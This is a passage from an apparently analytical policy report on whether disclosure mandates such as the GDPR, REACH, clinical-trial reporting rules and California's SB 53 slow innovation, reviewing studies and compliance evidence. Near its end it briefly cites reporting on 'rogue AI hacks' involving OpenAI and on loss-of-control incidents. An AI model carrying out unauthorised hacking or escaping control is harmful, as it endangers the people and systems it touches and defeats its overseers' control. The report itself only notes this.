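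No part of the 47% is a safe estimate of what a disclosure mandate alone would do. In Janßen and colleagues' theory, a developer releases an app if its expected revenue is greater than its development cost. The GDPR raises the cost and lowers the revenue. Privacy notices and records add to the cost, but so do conduct rules, such as having to build a way to delete data. Consent rules mainly reduce revenue. The researchers could see only how many apps developers released, so they could not separate these effects.

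Even perfect data might not let us cleanly divide the GDPR's effect between disclosure and consent. Suppose an app would cost €4,300 to develop and earn €5,000, for a profit of €700. Preparing notices and records would cost €300, and asking for consent would reduce advertising revenue by €500. Either duty alone would leave the app profitable, but together they would cause a loss of €100, so the developer would cancel it. It would make no sense to attribute three-eighths of the cancellation to disclosure because it accounts for €300 of the €800 burden.

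The survey of German developers gives some idea of what bothered them:

| Response | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Found administrative burdens a challenge | 86% |
| Found additional costs a challenge | 48% |
| Lacked knowledge of the law's details | 37% |
| Removed at least one app temporarily | 13.7% |
| Deleted at least one app permanently | 6.5% |
| Decided not to launch an app they had prepared | 8.6% |

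According to the paper's main text, one in seven developers removed an app from the market, but the appendix shows that these removals were temporary. Permanent deletions were half as common. But all the respondents were still in business, so the survey missed developers who had quit.

At first sight, the answers suggest paperwork was the main problem. Administrative burdens were by far the most common complaint, and respondents specifically mentioned having to update the privacy information for every app that did not yet comply. Limits on the use of personal data would have had little effect on the 62% of developers who said they collected no personally identifiable data. But a few hours of paperwork may be enough to make a hobbyist who earns nothing stop.

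But "administrative burdens" covers much more than disclosure. Developers also reported costs for legal advice and data protection officers, which they would need to follow the conduct rules even if they published nothing. Among developers with revenue, 38% said that advertising had become a less important source of it, which suggests that the consent rules also affected them.

Three features of the disclosure duties suggest that they contributed little to the GDPR's effect on small firms. First, Google had already told developers whose apps requested sensitive permissions to link to a valid privacy policy by March 2017, so the law's notice requirement added less for the most intrusive apps. Second, breach reporting costs a firm nothing unless it has a breach. Third, the records the law requires stay inside the company unless a regulator asks for them, so they reveal nothing to competitors.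 Disclosure may still have deterred some developers with little or no revenue, who could least afford any added cost.

This conclusion is about the combined effect of the GDPR's duties on millions of developers, many of them hobbyists. A developer large enough to face most of SB 53's duties could easily afford to produce the same documents. The GDPR evidence is therefore a poor guide to how SB 53's publication duties affect the companies that law mainly covers.

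### A narrower test: breach notification

American breach notification laws are much closer to pure disclosure than the GDPR is. California's law, the first, took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. These laws require companies to tell customers when someone has obtained certain personal data without permission. They do not generally require consent to collect the data, although some states have separate rules on security.

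Because states adopted these laws at different times, a researcher could compare the number of new firms in states that already had a law and states that did not. The main difficulty is that the duty to notify usually depends on where the customer lives. An online firm in a state without a law would still have to notify its Californian customers, so it would be a poor comparison for a firm in California. Comparing local businesses with few customers elsewhere would be more reliable, but these businesses are less likely to be developing new technology.

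A duty to notify people of data breaches should have little effect on entry. If a start-up has a 1% chance of a breach each year and notification would cost it $50,000, the duty costs it $500 a year on average. Lost customers could make a breach much more expensive, but a start-up can reduce that risk by storing less data or protecting it better. The law might therefore shift spending from new features to security without reducing total spending. A researcher who counted only product releases would record this as a slowdown.

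### Simplifying the GDPR

The EU is now revising both the GDPR's paperwork requirements and its limits on using data. In November 2026, the European Parliament voted on Omnibus IV, a package of measures for smaller companies (European Parliament, *Plenary round-up*, 2026). One measure would exempt firms with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping full records of how they use personal data, except for high-risk uses (Le Monde Informatique, *RGPD*, 2026).

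Under the package, a small mid-cap company must also generally have annual turnover of no more than €200 million or a balance sheet of no more than €172 million, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). The Commission had proposed limits of 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. After the vote, the Council, which represents national governments, still had to formally approve the package.

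The current exemption covers organisations with fewer than 250 employees unless they handle personal data regularly, so it does little for most app developers. The change would help many small firms as well as medium-sized ones. Because it would remove a documentation duty but keep the basic limits on using data, it would be a better natural experiment than the original law. If firms just below 1,000 employees released more products afterwards than firms just above, record-keeping would be a likely cause. But a company with 900 employees is not a new entrant, and the smallest firms would have no comparison group of similar size.

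The Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal from November 2025, would change more of the law. The Commission said it would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). On disclosure, it would simplify the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations and give each country a single entry point for reporting incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

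The same proposal would loosen conduct rules. Websites would no longer need consent for cookies that measure audience size or keep a device secure, and developers could use some sensitive personal data to build AI systems if they applied safeguards. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data.

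Negotiations between the two institutions cannot start until Parliament agrees its position. In its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members have proposed to the GDPR and cookie provisions.

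## Did chemical safety reporting change what was invented?

The EU's chemical safety law, REACH, seems to have changed the direction of chemical research more than its speed. After the EU began publishing a list of the most hazardous substances, European patents in the affected areas contained more novel and less toxic compounds. Apart from a decline that was already under way, a group of firms that had registered chemicals filed patents at much the same rate as before. But REACH also restricts and bans substances, so its disclosure duties can explain only part of the change.

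### Data before sale

REACH requires firms to register a substance before selling it, a principle known as "no data, no market". Firms must report the substance's hazards, uses and safe handling to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and the required tests become more extensive at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Firms had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register substances already on the market, with earlier deadlines for larger volumes and some especially hazardous substances.

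Ghisetti and Quatraro (2015), in *Regulatory push-pull effects on innovation*, put the standard fee for a large firm registering a substance alone at €1,600 for up to 10 tonnes and €31,000 for more than 1,000 tonnes. Producing the data costs far more. The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015) estimated that firms spent about €459 million registering 2,998 substances in 2013, or roughly €153,000 per substance.

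Firms that make the same substance normally submit a joint dossier and split the cost. If five firms need the same €300,000 set of tests, sharing cuts their total cost from €1.5 million to €300,000. It also compensates a firm that has already paid for the tests, so the proprietary cost is smaller than if competitors could use the results for free. An equal split still favours larger producers, because each firm's €60,000 share comes to about €670 a tonne for a firm selling 90 tonnes a year and €6,000 a tonne for one selling 10. The Commission's study found that some cost-sharing terms from 2010 were unfair and discriminatory.

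| Part of REACH | What happens | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Firms send ECHA safety data, and run tests if the data do not exist | Disclosure, combined with a conduct rule on testing |
| Joint dossiers | Firms share test data and costs | Conduct |
| Public database | ECHA publishes much of the registration data | Disclosure |
| Evaluation | Authorities check dossiers and can order more tests | Mostly conduct |
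| Candidate list | ECHA names substances of very high concern, and suppliers must tell customers about them | Disclosure |
| Authorisation | Firms need permission to keep using certain substances | Conduct |
| Restriction | The EU limits or bans a substance | Conduct |

Substances of very high concern include those that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, and those that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Putting one on the candidate list does not ban it, but suppliers must then tell business customers if a product contains more than 0.1% of it by weight.

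Some substances on the candidate list later move to a separate authorisation list. After a "sunset date", firms need permission to keep using them (APA Engineering, 2026). Restrictions can apply to any substance and range from handling precautions to near-total bans, according to Linklaters' *Simplification of EU Chemicals Regulation*. The candidate list therefore both discloses information and warns firms that a conduct rule may follow, so it is hard to tell whether its effects come from the disclosure or the warning.

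### The American approach

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires much less. A firm that wants to make or import a chemical not on the official inventory must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a pre-manufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. The notice must include any safety data the firm has, but the firm need not run new tests. Until Congress amended the law in 2016, the firm could begin production if the agency did not act in time. The agency must now reach a decision on the chemical's risks before production can begin.

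The American system relies more on reporting to the regulator than on publication, because firms can often keep a new chemical's identity confidential. It also gives firms a reason not to test their chemicals. REACH removes that reason by requiring tests.

The two laws also treat old chemicals differently. The American inventory began with about 62,000 existing substances, which needed no notice. Europe had a similar bias toward old substances before REACH. Firms had to notify the authorities of new substances from 10 kilograms a year, but could sell most substances that were on the market before September 1981 without new tests. REACH raised the threshold for new substances to one tonne a year and extended the testing duty to old ones. That should have encouraged firms to develop new substances even if the EU had never banned anything.

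### More compounds in each patent

Biggi (2023), in *Risk, Precaution, and Regulation in Chemical Search and Innovation*, studied 3,120 inventions whose patents were filed at the European Patent Office between 1978 and 2016. Each invention involved at least one of 44 substances that ECHA put on the candidate list between 2008 and 2011. Biggi used a database of chemical structures to count the compounds in each patent's claims, which define what the patent protects.

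About 31% of the inventions came after ECHA had listed the substance. Biggi compared these with earlier inventions using propensity score matching. A statistical model estimated each patent's probability of belonging to the later group from features such as its technical field, number of inventors and number of citations to earlier patents, and Biggi matched later patents with earlier ones that had similar probabilities. The later patents claimed 39.8% more compounds, and 23% more compounds that no previous European patent had claimed.

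The matching did not account for filing year. Some of the earlier patents date from the 1970s, so if chemical patents were getting longer anyway, this method would attribute the trend to REACH.

The printed standard errors also do not support the stated 1% significance level. The standard error for the 39.8% increase is 15.825. If that is a number of compounds, the corresponding increase is about 28 compounds, or 39.8% of the 69 in an average patent. The increase would then be 1.7 times its standard error, but significance at the 1% level requires about 2.6 times.

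Even a reliable increase in compounds per patent would not show faster progress. Chemical patents often list hundreds of alternatives to protect the few that matter. An applicant who fears that the EU will ban an ingredient has good reason to add substitutes to the list, whether or not anyone plans to make them. The total number of compounds could also fall if inventors file fewer patents. Suppose they file 100 patents a year with 50 compounds each, and after a new law they file 60 with 70 compounds each. Compounds per patent have risen by 40%, but the total has fallen from 5,000 to 4,200.

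The sample also leaves out inventions that avoid all 44 listed substances, which REACH was meant to encourage, because every patent in it claims at least one of them.

### Less toxic inventions

Biggi (2024), in *Steering responsible innovation*, used a better method, a staggered difference-in-differences comparison of patents from 1990 to 2016. This method works because ECHA listed substances in different years. If ECHA listed substance A in 2008 and substance B in 2011, patents involving B could serve as the comparison group for patents involving A until 2011. A general trend towards longer patents would affect both groups and so cancel out. Biggi also gave more weight to comparison patents that resembled the affected ones.

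The novelty of patented chemicals rose substantially after listing, and their toxicity fell significantly. Applicants could have produced both results merely by adding safer substitutes to their claims, so the study is better evidence of where inventors were looking than of how many useful chemicals they found.

Firms working with similar substances may have expected ECHA to list theirs next. If they also changed course, the comparison would understate the effect of listing.

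The 2023 paper describes listing as a ban on any use without authorisation, but only the authorisation list has that effect. Both papers therefore measure the combined effect of publicity, the duty to inform customers and the threat of later restrictions. They cannot show what effect listing would have had without the threat of a ban.

### No clear change in the number of patents

Ghisetti and Quatraro tested whether firms patented more after REACH. They studied about 290 firms in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Spain that had registered a substance for use in food production. These firms filed fewer patents on average from 2008 to 2011 than from 2004 to 2007. However, chemical patenting in Europe had been falling since 2000. After removing that trend, Ghisetti and Quatraro found no significant change in the firms' total patents, chemical patents or environmental patents.

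This is weak evidence that REACH had no effect. The law covered every European firm above the tonnage threshold, so the study had no comparison group, and the financial crisis began soon after the law took effect. The data also end a year after the first registration deadline and seven years before the last. Firms that stopped selling a substance to avoid registering it could be missing from the sample.

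The result also provides almost no evidence about small firms. Firms in the sample filed 895,123 patent applications between 1990 and 2011, an average of about 3,100 each. Companies of that size could absorb registration costs much more easily than a small manufacturer.

Ghisetti and Quatraro's findings are compatible with Biggi's. A company can file the same number of patents as before but cover different chemicals.

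### Research staff moved to compliance

The Commission's study surveyed 1,076 firms by telephone and received 566 responses to an online survey. In the telephone survey, 26% of firms said REACH had led them to do more research, but only 8% did in the online survey. Many firms also reported launching products based on knowledge gained through compliance. When the researchers followed up on these reports, only 6 of the 28 firms that replied had realised a business opportunity.

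About a third of firms said they had moved research staff to compliance work, in some cases only temporarily. Among 75 firms that estimated the share of staff involved, 36% put it below a tenth and 27% put it above a quarter. Taking the midpoint of each range gives an average of about 20%. If a third of all firms moved that share, the average firm lost about 7% of its research staff to compliance. The estimate is rough, but it suggests a noticeable but limited reduction in research.

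Some firms also took longer to bring products to market. Of the 196 firms that answered a question about this, 54% reported no change, 18% a delay of less than six months and 17% a longer delay. Another 1% said REACH had saved time. These answers cover the whole law, so a delay could come from preparing safety data, running tests or replacing a restricted substance.

The candidate list offers better evidence about disclosure. About 30% of firms in the telephone survey made or used a listed substance. Of these, 30% looked for alternative formulations using existing substances, about three times the 9% that began developing new substances as replacements.

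Some of this pressure came from customers. Manufacturers and retailers asked suppliers to remove listed substances even at concentrations below 0.1%, where suppliers had no duty to report them. No rule required the removal either, so publishing the substances' names seems to have affected demand directly.

In the online survey, 20% of firms said the candidate list had stimulated new products, compared with 13% for ECHA's public database and 5% for preparing their own registration dossiers. A short list of substances to avoid may have been more useful to inventors than a large collection of safety data. But industry representatives said that leaving a substance on the list for years without a decision could discourage investment, because nobody knew whether a product would remain legal.

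Small firms reported more trouble with costs and saw few benefits. In many, the same person handles both research and compliance, so preparing a dossier takes time away from product development. When a substance they produced was being considered for restriction, 17% of small and medium-sized firms withdrew it, compared with 5% of large firms. REACH exempts some research from registration to protect innovation, but large firms submitted 82% of the notifications under this exemption. Like the survey of German app developers, these surveys missed firms that had closed.

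### Publishing pollution

The US Toxics Release Inventory is closer to pure disclosure than REACH is, because the law that created it set no limits on chemical releases. Congress passed that law in 1986, after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India. Industrial plants that use more than a set amount of certain chemicals must report each year how much they release into the air, water and land, and the EPA publishes each plant's figures.

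Reported releases fell substantially over the next decade, but other pollution rules became stricter in the same period. A plant can also cut its releases without inventing anything, by fitting an existing filter or switching to a chemical outside the Inventory. Lower releases are therefore not evidence that research became cleaner. The EPA later added chemicals and industries to the Inventory, so a researcher could test whether reporting changed what firms invented by comparing the patents of newly covered firms with those of similar firms. The distinction between pollution and invention matters because, under fracking disclosure, water contamination fell while companies experimented less.

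Evidence on corporate reporting concerns how much firms innovate rather than what they invent. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Environmental and Social Disclosure Affect Innovation at Companies?*, Brian Gibbons of Pennsylvania State University describes a study of 87 mandatory reporting rules in 39 countries. After a rule took effect, research spending at affected firms rose by 5% and patent applications by 60%, or about three more applications per firm. The increase was larger at firms that relied on selling shares to fund research, and firms raised more money this way after the rules. This supports the theory that disclosure makes funding cheaper.

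A 5% increase in spending seems too small to explain 60% more patent applications. Firms may have become more productive, or they may have patented inventions they would previously have kept secret, as American companies did when they had to reveal more about their revenue. Gibbons did not measure whether the new patents were for cleaner technology.

### Safer products and postponed ones

Firms have a stronger reason to replace a chemical when the law limits its use than when they only have to report it. Phthalates are industrial chemicals that can interfere with hormones. Patents on alternatives to them increased as legal limits became stricter, according to a report by the Center for International Environmental Law, an American campaign group, described in Chemistry World. This fits the Porter hypothesis, but counting substitutes doesn't show what other research firms gave up to develop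 them.

Suppose three of a paint company's ten chemists spend two years replacing a listed pigment. The company's paint becomes safer, its research budget stays the same, and it may file as many patents as before, but it has postponed six chemist-years of work on other products. Many firms told the Commission's researchers that they did not consider this kind of substitution innovation, because it did not make their products more competitive.

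REACH probably delayed some products in this way, though none of these studies measures the total delay. There is stronger evidence that its list of specific substances that could be banned redirected research towards safer ones. SB 53 does not threaten to ban any model, so its publication duties alone are less likely to redirect AI research as much.

### The shelved revision

The Commission had planned a major revision of REACH since 2020. Its internal review body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft in September 2025, and in April 2026 Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that the Commission would not propose one. The Commission can still change the law's technical annexes without a vote in the European Parliament. It could use this power to require more safety data for substances sold in small quantities, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially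 Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Comparing substances just above and below the affected tonnage would then help researchers isolate the cost of reporting.

The EU is meanwhile adding conduct rules. It adopted 11 chemical restrictions between 2022 and July 2026, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026). On 19 November, ECHA's committee for socio-economic analysis adopted its final opinion on restricting PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals, after almost five and a half years of formal evaluation (Blue Frog Scientific, *Universal PFAS Restriction*, 2026). Boursorama expects legislation in early 2027 (*Polluants éternels*, 2026).

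Britain has its own version of REACH, and has postponed its first deadline for submitting safety data from October 2026 to October 2029 (Ranger, 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). British firms that sell only at home will therefore have several more years without that reporting cost, but those that export to the EU still need EU registration for their chemicals.

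## Do firms comply with disclosure mandates in substance?

Many firms comply late, leave out important details or do not comply at all. Clinical trial sponsors appear not to have posted thousands of legally required results, and frontier AI developers often revise their safety frameworks without saying which commitments they changed. Competitors cannot learn from information a firm withholds, so poor compliance makes a mandate's effect on the pace of development smaller and harder to detect.

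### Trial results withheld from rivals

Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a pharmaceutical company 13% less likely to report its trial results.

*Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao 2022), a working paper, uses difference-in-differences to compare trials in diseases where the FDA had approved a new competing drug with trials in diseases where it had not yet done so. It covers Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials that began in 2007 or later and ended by 2019. The competing drugs all had priority review, a status the FDA gives to drugs that are likely to be significant improvements. These reviews take 226 days on average but vary widely, so companies could not predict exactly when a rival would win approval. After an approval, the share of trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov within two years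 fell by 5.3 percentage points relative to the comparison trials, against an average of 41%.

Reporting fell by similar amounts for projects that stalled and projects that advanced to the next stage, so companies were not just hiding failures. The theory of unravelling, in which silence signals bad news, does not predict this. Companies may withhold a good result because it can show rivals where to invest. Publishing it early can also help rivals challenge a later patent on a new use of the drug, and Kao found signs that companies delayed their reports for this reason.

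Kao estimates that companies would have reported the results of 1,374 more trials if competition had not influenced their decisions. Much of this withholding was probably legal, because many of the trials ended before 2017, when sponsors could still keep results for unapproved drugs private. The study is therefore better evidence of why companies withhold results than of how often they break the law.

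Another study, described by Informa Connect, found that companies under intense competition disclosed their results faster, but they also changed the wording of their research objectives after the trial ended and published accompanying papers with a more positive tone. The two studies' findings on timing differ, but both suggest that competition makes disclosure less informative.

### Missed deadlines and missing fines

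*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due under the Final Rule by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 40.9% of these trials, and for 63.8% by the date of the study.

Secrecy cannot explain all of these failures. After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. US government sponsors, which have little reason to fear competitors, met the deadline for only 31.4% of their trials. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest.

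These differences fit the explanation in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), which attributes unreported results mostly to staff turnover, missed deadlines and confusion about who is responsible. But companies' overdue trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, so some companies may have been withholding results deliberately.

Reporting has improved since then, but many results are still missing. In 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the studies most likely to be covered had no results in the database. An independent tracker's figure was 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. The share in 2019 was 36.2%. These figures cover different sets of trials, and some of the improvement may be because sponsors of older trials have had more time to report.

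On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. Formal action is much rarer. In July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list showed eight notices of noncompliance since April 2021 and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported two more notices, sent to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October.

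The FDA could have imposed at least $37.43 billion in fines, according to an older estimate from the Oxford tracker cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored*. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency rejected a petition to start fining sponsors but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings. TranspariMED, which campaigns for the release of trial results, partly blames the way Congress wrote the law, under which the FDA must examine each trial's files to establish a violation.

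A mandate can work without fines. Cunningham and colleagues found that companies published more of their failures after the Final Rule, even though the FDA fined nobody.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

An AI developer can publish its safety framework on time and still make it hard for readers to see what it has promised. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and checked whether the developer had told readers what changed in each revision, for example in a changelog or blog post.

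Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer must disclose or what happens as a result. Suppose a developer promised to test its models every three months and now promises to do so every six. The change is announced if the developer writes in the changelog that tests will be less frequent, partially announced if it mentions only a revised testing schedule, and silent if it does not mention testing.

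Developers published accounts for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They left 118 of these silent and partially announced another 134. Zhu calculates two rates:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71%.

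The figures leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline. Including them would have lowered the rate, because a redline marks every edit. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, which contained 86 material changes. In its account of that revision, Anthropic fully identified only 28 of them. It did not mention, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

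Developers were more open about the commitments they strengthened than about those they loosened:

| Type of change | Number in the eight revisions | Share not fully identified (strict rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 187 | 70% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% |
| Added | 151 | 62% |

Seven of the eight revisions showed this difference between weakened and strengthened commitments. If the direction of a change made no difference, at least seven of the eight would show this pattern by chance about 3.5% of the time. That calculation treats the revisions as independent, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind each made two of them.

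A company's account of its own changes can mislead. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new version refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, yet the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Across all twelve revisions, 230 changes weakened existing commitments, removed them or moved them to another document. These made up 75% of the changes to existing commitments, but they don't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Developers also strengthened fewer than 80 commitments and added 173 new ones, and with the additions included, the 230 changes are slightly less than half of all material changes. A simple count also gives a minor reporting promise the same weight as a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

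### How reliable the measure is

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to code the commitments and then decided the disputed cases alone. Zhu had also written the coding rules and knew what the study was meant to test, and no other person coded the documents independently. In the reliability checks, different Claude models applied the rules in similar ways, but they could all share the same mistake. Using an Anthropic model to judge Anthropic's own framework is another reason to want human checks.

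Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on how fully developers had announced a change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The models agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether the account mentioned the change at all. The lenient rate of 30% is therefore more reliable than the strict rate of 64%.

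Both rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

When a developer changes its framework without announcing it, anyone with both versions can still compare them, so a rival can find out what changed fairly easily. Silent revision mainly makes it harder for the public and regulators to hold developers to their promises. But outsiders can't compare versions if the old text is no longer available. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework with a changelog covering four versions, but it withdrew the first three from the website that hosted them, so outsiders cannot check the changelog.

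SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for a description of how and why the framework changed. A general summary can satisfy both. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

### Promises that are hard to break

When commitments are vague, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has kept them. Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A developer that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could do much better without inventing new methods.

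Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and SB 53 does not require developers to meet them, so these scores do not measure compliance. The more relevant finding is that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A developer that has promised only to consider a pause can continue without breaking its commitment. The framework then puts little pressure on the developer to slow down, even though the law makes the framework binding.

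Developers were also becoming less open in general before SB 53 took effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, after an earlier improvement. Part of the drop may come from the new questions and companies added to the index in 2025. The index also covers subjects that SB 53 does not, such as training data. Still, the decline suggests that developers might have published less in 2026 if no law had required disclosure.

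### SB 53's first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk but had not applied the safeguards that the group believed OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary in this case.

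The dispute was about whether the extra safeguards applied only to models with a certain degree of autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove its model lacked this autonomy and should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law but has not publicly announced a penalty.

The accusation concerned a conduct rule, but disclosure made it possible, because outsiders could compare OpenAI's risk rating with its published promises.

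Zhu found 44 material changes in the framework that xAI revised in June 2026, but no published explanation for them. xAI may therefore have failed to publish reasons that SB 53 requires. The law requires reasons only for a material modification, which it does not define, and Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking it.

Outsiders cannot yet judge whether developers comply with the confidential reporting duties. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page gives instructions for submitting reports, but the first anonymized summary of incidents is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

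A short summary would not prove that developers had concealed incidents, because SB 53 covers only some of them. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

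### How weak compliance distorts estimates

If a study finds that a mandate did not affect innovation, it may be because firms disclosed little. Few companies obeyed Germany's accounting rule before 2007, and innovation fell once the government enforced it. A researcher studying only the earlier period might have concluded that the rule was harmless.

Suppose that publishing every trial result would reduce the number of new projects by 20%, compared with publishing none. A new law raises the share of results that firms publish from 60% to 75%. The expected fall in projects is:

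0.15 × 20% = 3%

A study with a margin of error of 5 percentage points would probably miss the 3% fall. With a more precise estimate, a researcher could divide the fall by the 15-point increase in publication and find that full disclosure causes a 20% fall.

That calculation assumes the law affected projects only through publication. If firms also cut projects to pay for paperwork, dividing by 0.15 would wrongly attribute those cuts to publication and magnify them.

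The calculation also assumes that each additional disclosure has the same effect, which Kao's findings make doubtful. Companies withhold more when they face strong competition, so the results they publish may be the ones that hurt them least. Full compliance could then reduce their incentive to innovate by more than calculated. It could also help rivals more, since the withheld results may be the most useful.

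Strategic waiting makes the effect harder to estimate, because in Cunningham and colleagues' model a firm waits only if it is likely enough to see its rival's result. A poorly enforced law might therefore have no effect on when firms invest, but a modest improvement in compliance could be enough to make them wait.

For SB 53, researchers would first need to measure how much more developers disclosed because of the law. Zhu has released the collected frameworks, so researchers can compare what developers published before and after the law took effect. They should also check whether developers loosened commitments that would otherwise have delayed a model. If a developer replaced a promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, researchers could learn little from its release schedule about the effect of a binding commitment.

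## Have publication duties slowed frontier AI developers?

There is no sign so far that SB 53's publication duties have slowed frontier AI developers. The paperwork costs a large developer a tiny fraction of its revenue, and the best models have improved about as fast since the law took effect in January 2026 as they did in 2025. However, a small slowdown would not show up in the available data, and other changes in 2026 also affected the pace of development.

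### Hours of paperwork

The most detailed estimates of a state law's compliance burden come from language models. For the June 2025 op-ed *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) had several leading models read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Anthropic's Claude produced some of the highest estimates. Its *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* puts the work at 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 a year after that.

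At an assumed $150 an hour, Claude's first-year estimate comes to:

2,100 × $150 = $315,000

2,800 × $150 = $420,000

Most of the duties in the final law apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the higher figure is at most 0.084% of a covered company's revenue. Costs in later years would be $180,000 to $240,000, or less than 0.05% of revenue.

The estimate is unreliable because the hours Claude listed for each duty add up to only 1,900 to 2,600 in the first year and 800 to 1,115 in later years, well below the totals it stated.

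Claude also assessed a bill that New York later cut back. That version included two conduct rules, annual outside audits and protections for employees who report dangers. Without them, the first-year items in Claude's estimate total 1,400 to 1,950 hours. The final law has other duties that the analysis leaves out, including registration and a transparency report for each new model. A developer that releases many models a year could spend more time on those reports than on its framework.

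In an earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart asked three models how many hours a company would need to comply with a proposed federal rule that would have made AI developers report to the Commerce Department every quarter. For the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart suspected that official estimates are too low. The department expected the rule to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, which is 333 hours each if all 15 had to report, but 1,000 if only five did. This range makes the official estimate hard to use as a check on the models.

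The paperwork would be a small expense for these companies even if Claude's higher estimate were ten times too low. It would then come to $4.2 million, which is 0.84% of revenue for the smallest large developer and 0.008% for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

### Testing costs more than writing

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest rules then under negotiation for general-purpose models in Europe. Compliance would have cost about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, or 0.07% of the investment needed to build it, and about €820,000, or 1.34%, for a model trained with 10^24 operations. The share is larger for the smaller model because much of the cost is fixed.

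Almost all of this money would have gone toward complying with conduct rules. Of the €1.4 million, about €1.05 million was for testing the model and €330,000 for a quality management system. The Future Society estimated technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000, based on a European Commission figure for a different kind of AI system.

The percentages are low partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse. If the same chips trained four models, compliance would cost nearly 0.3% of the investment in each of the largest models. The Future Society also used the results to argue for stricter rules.

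### Lawyers, delays and several state laws

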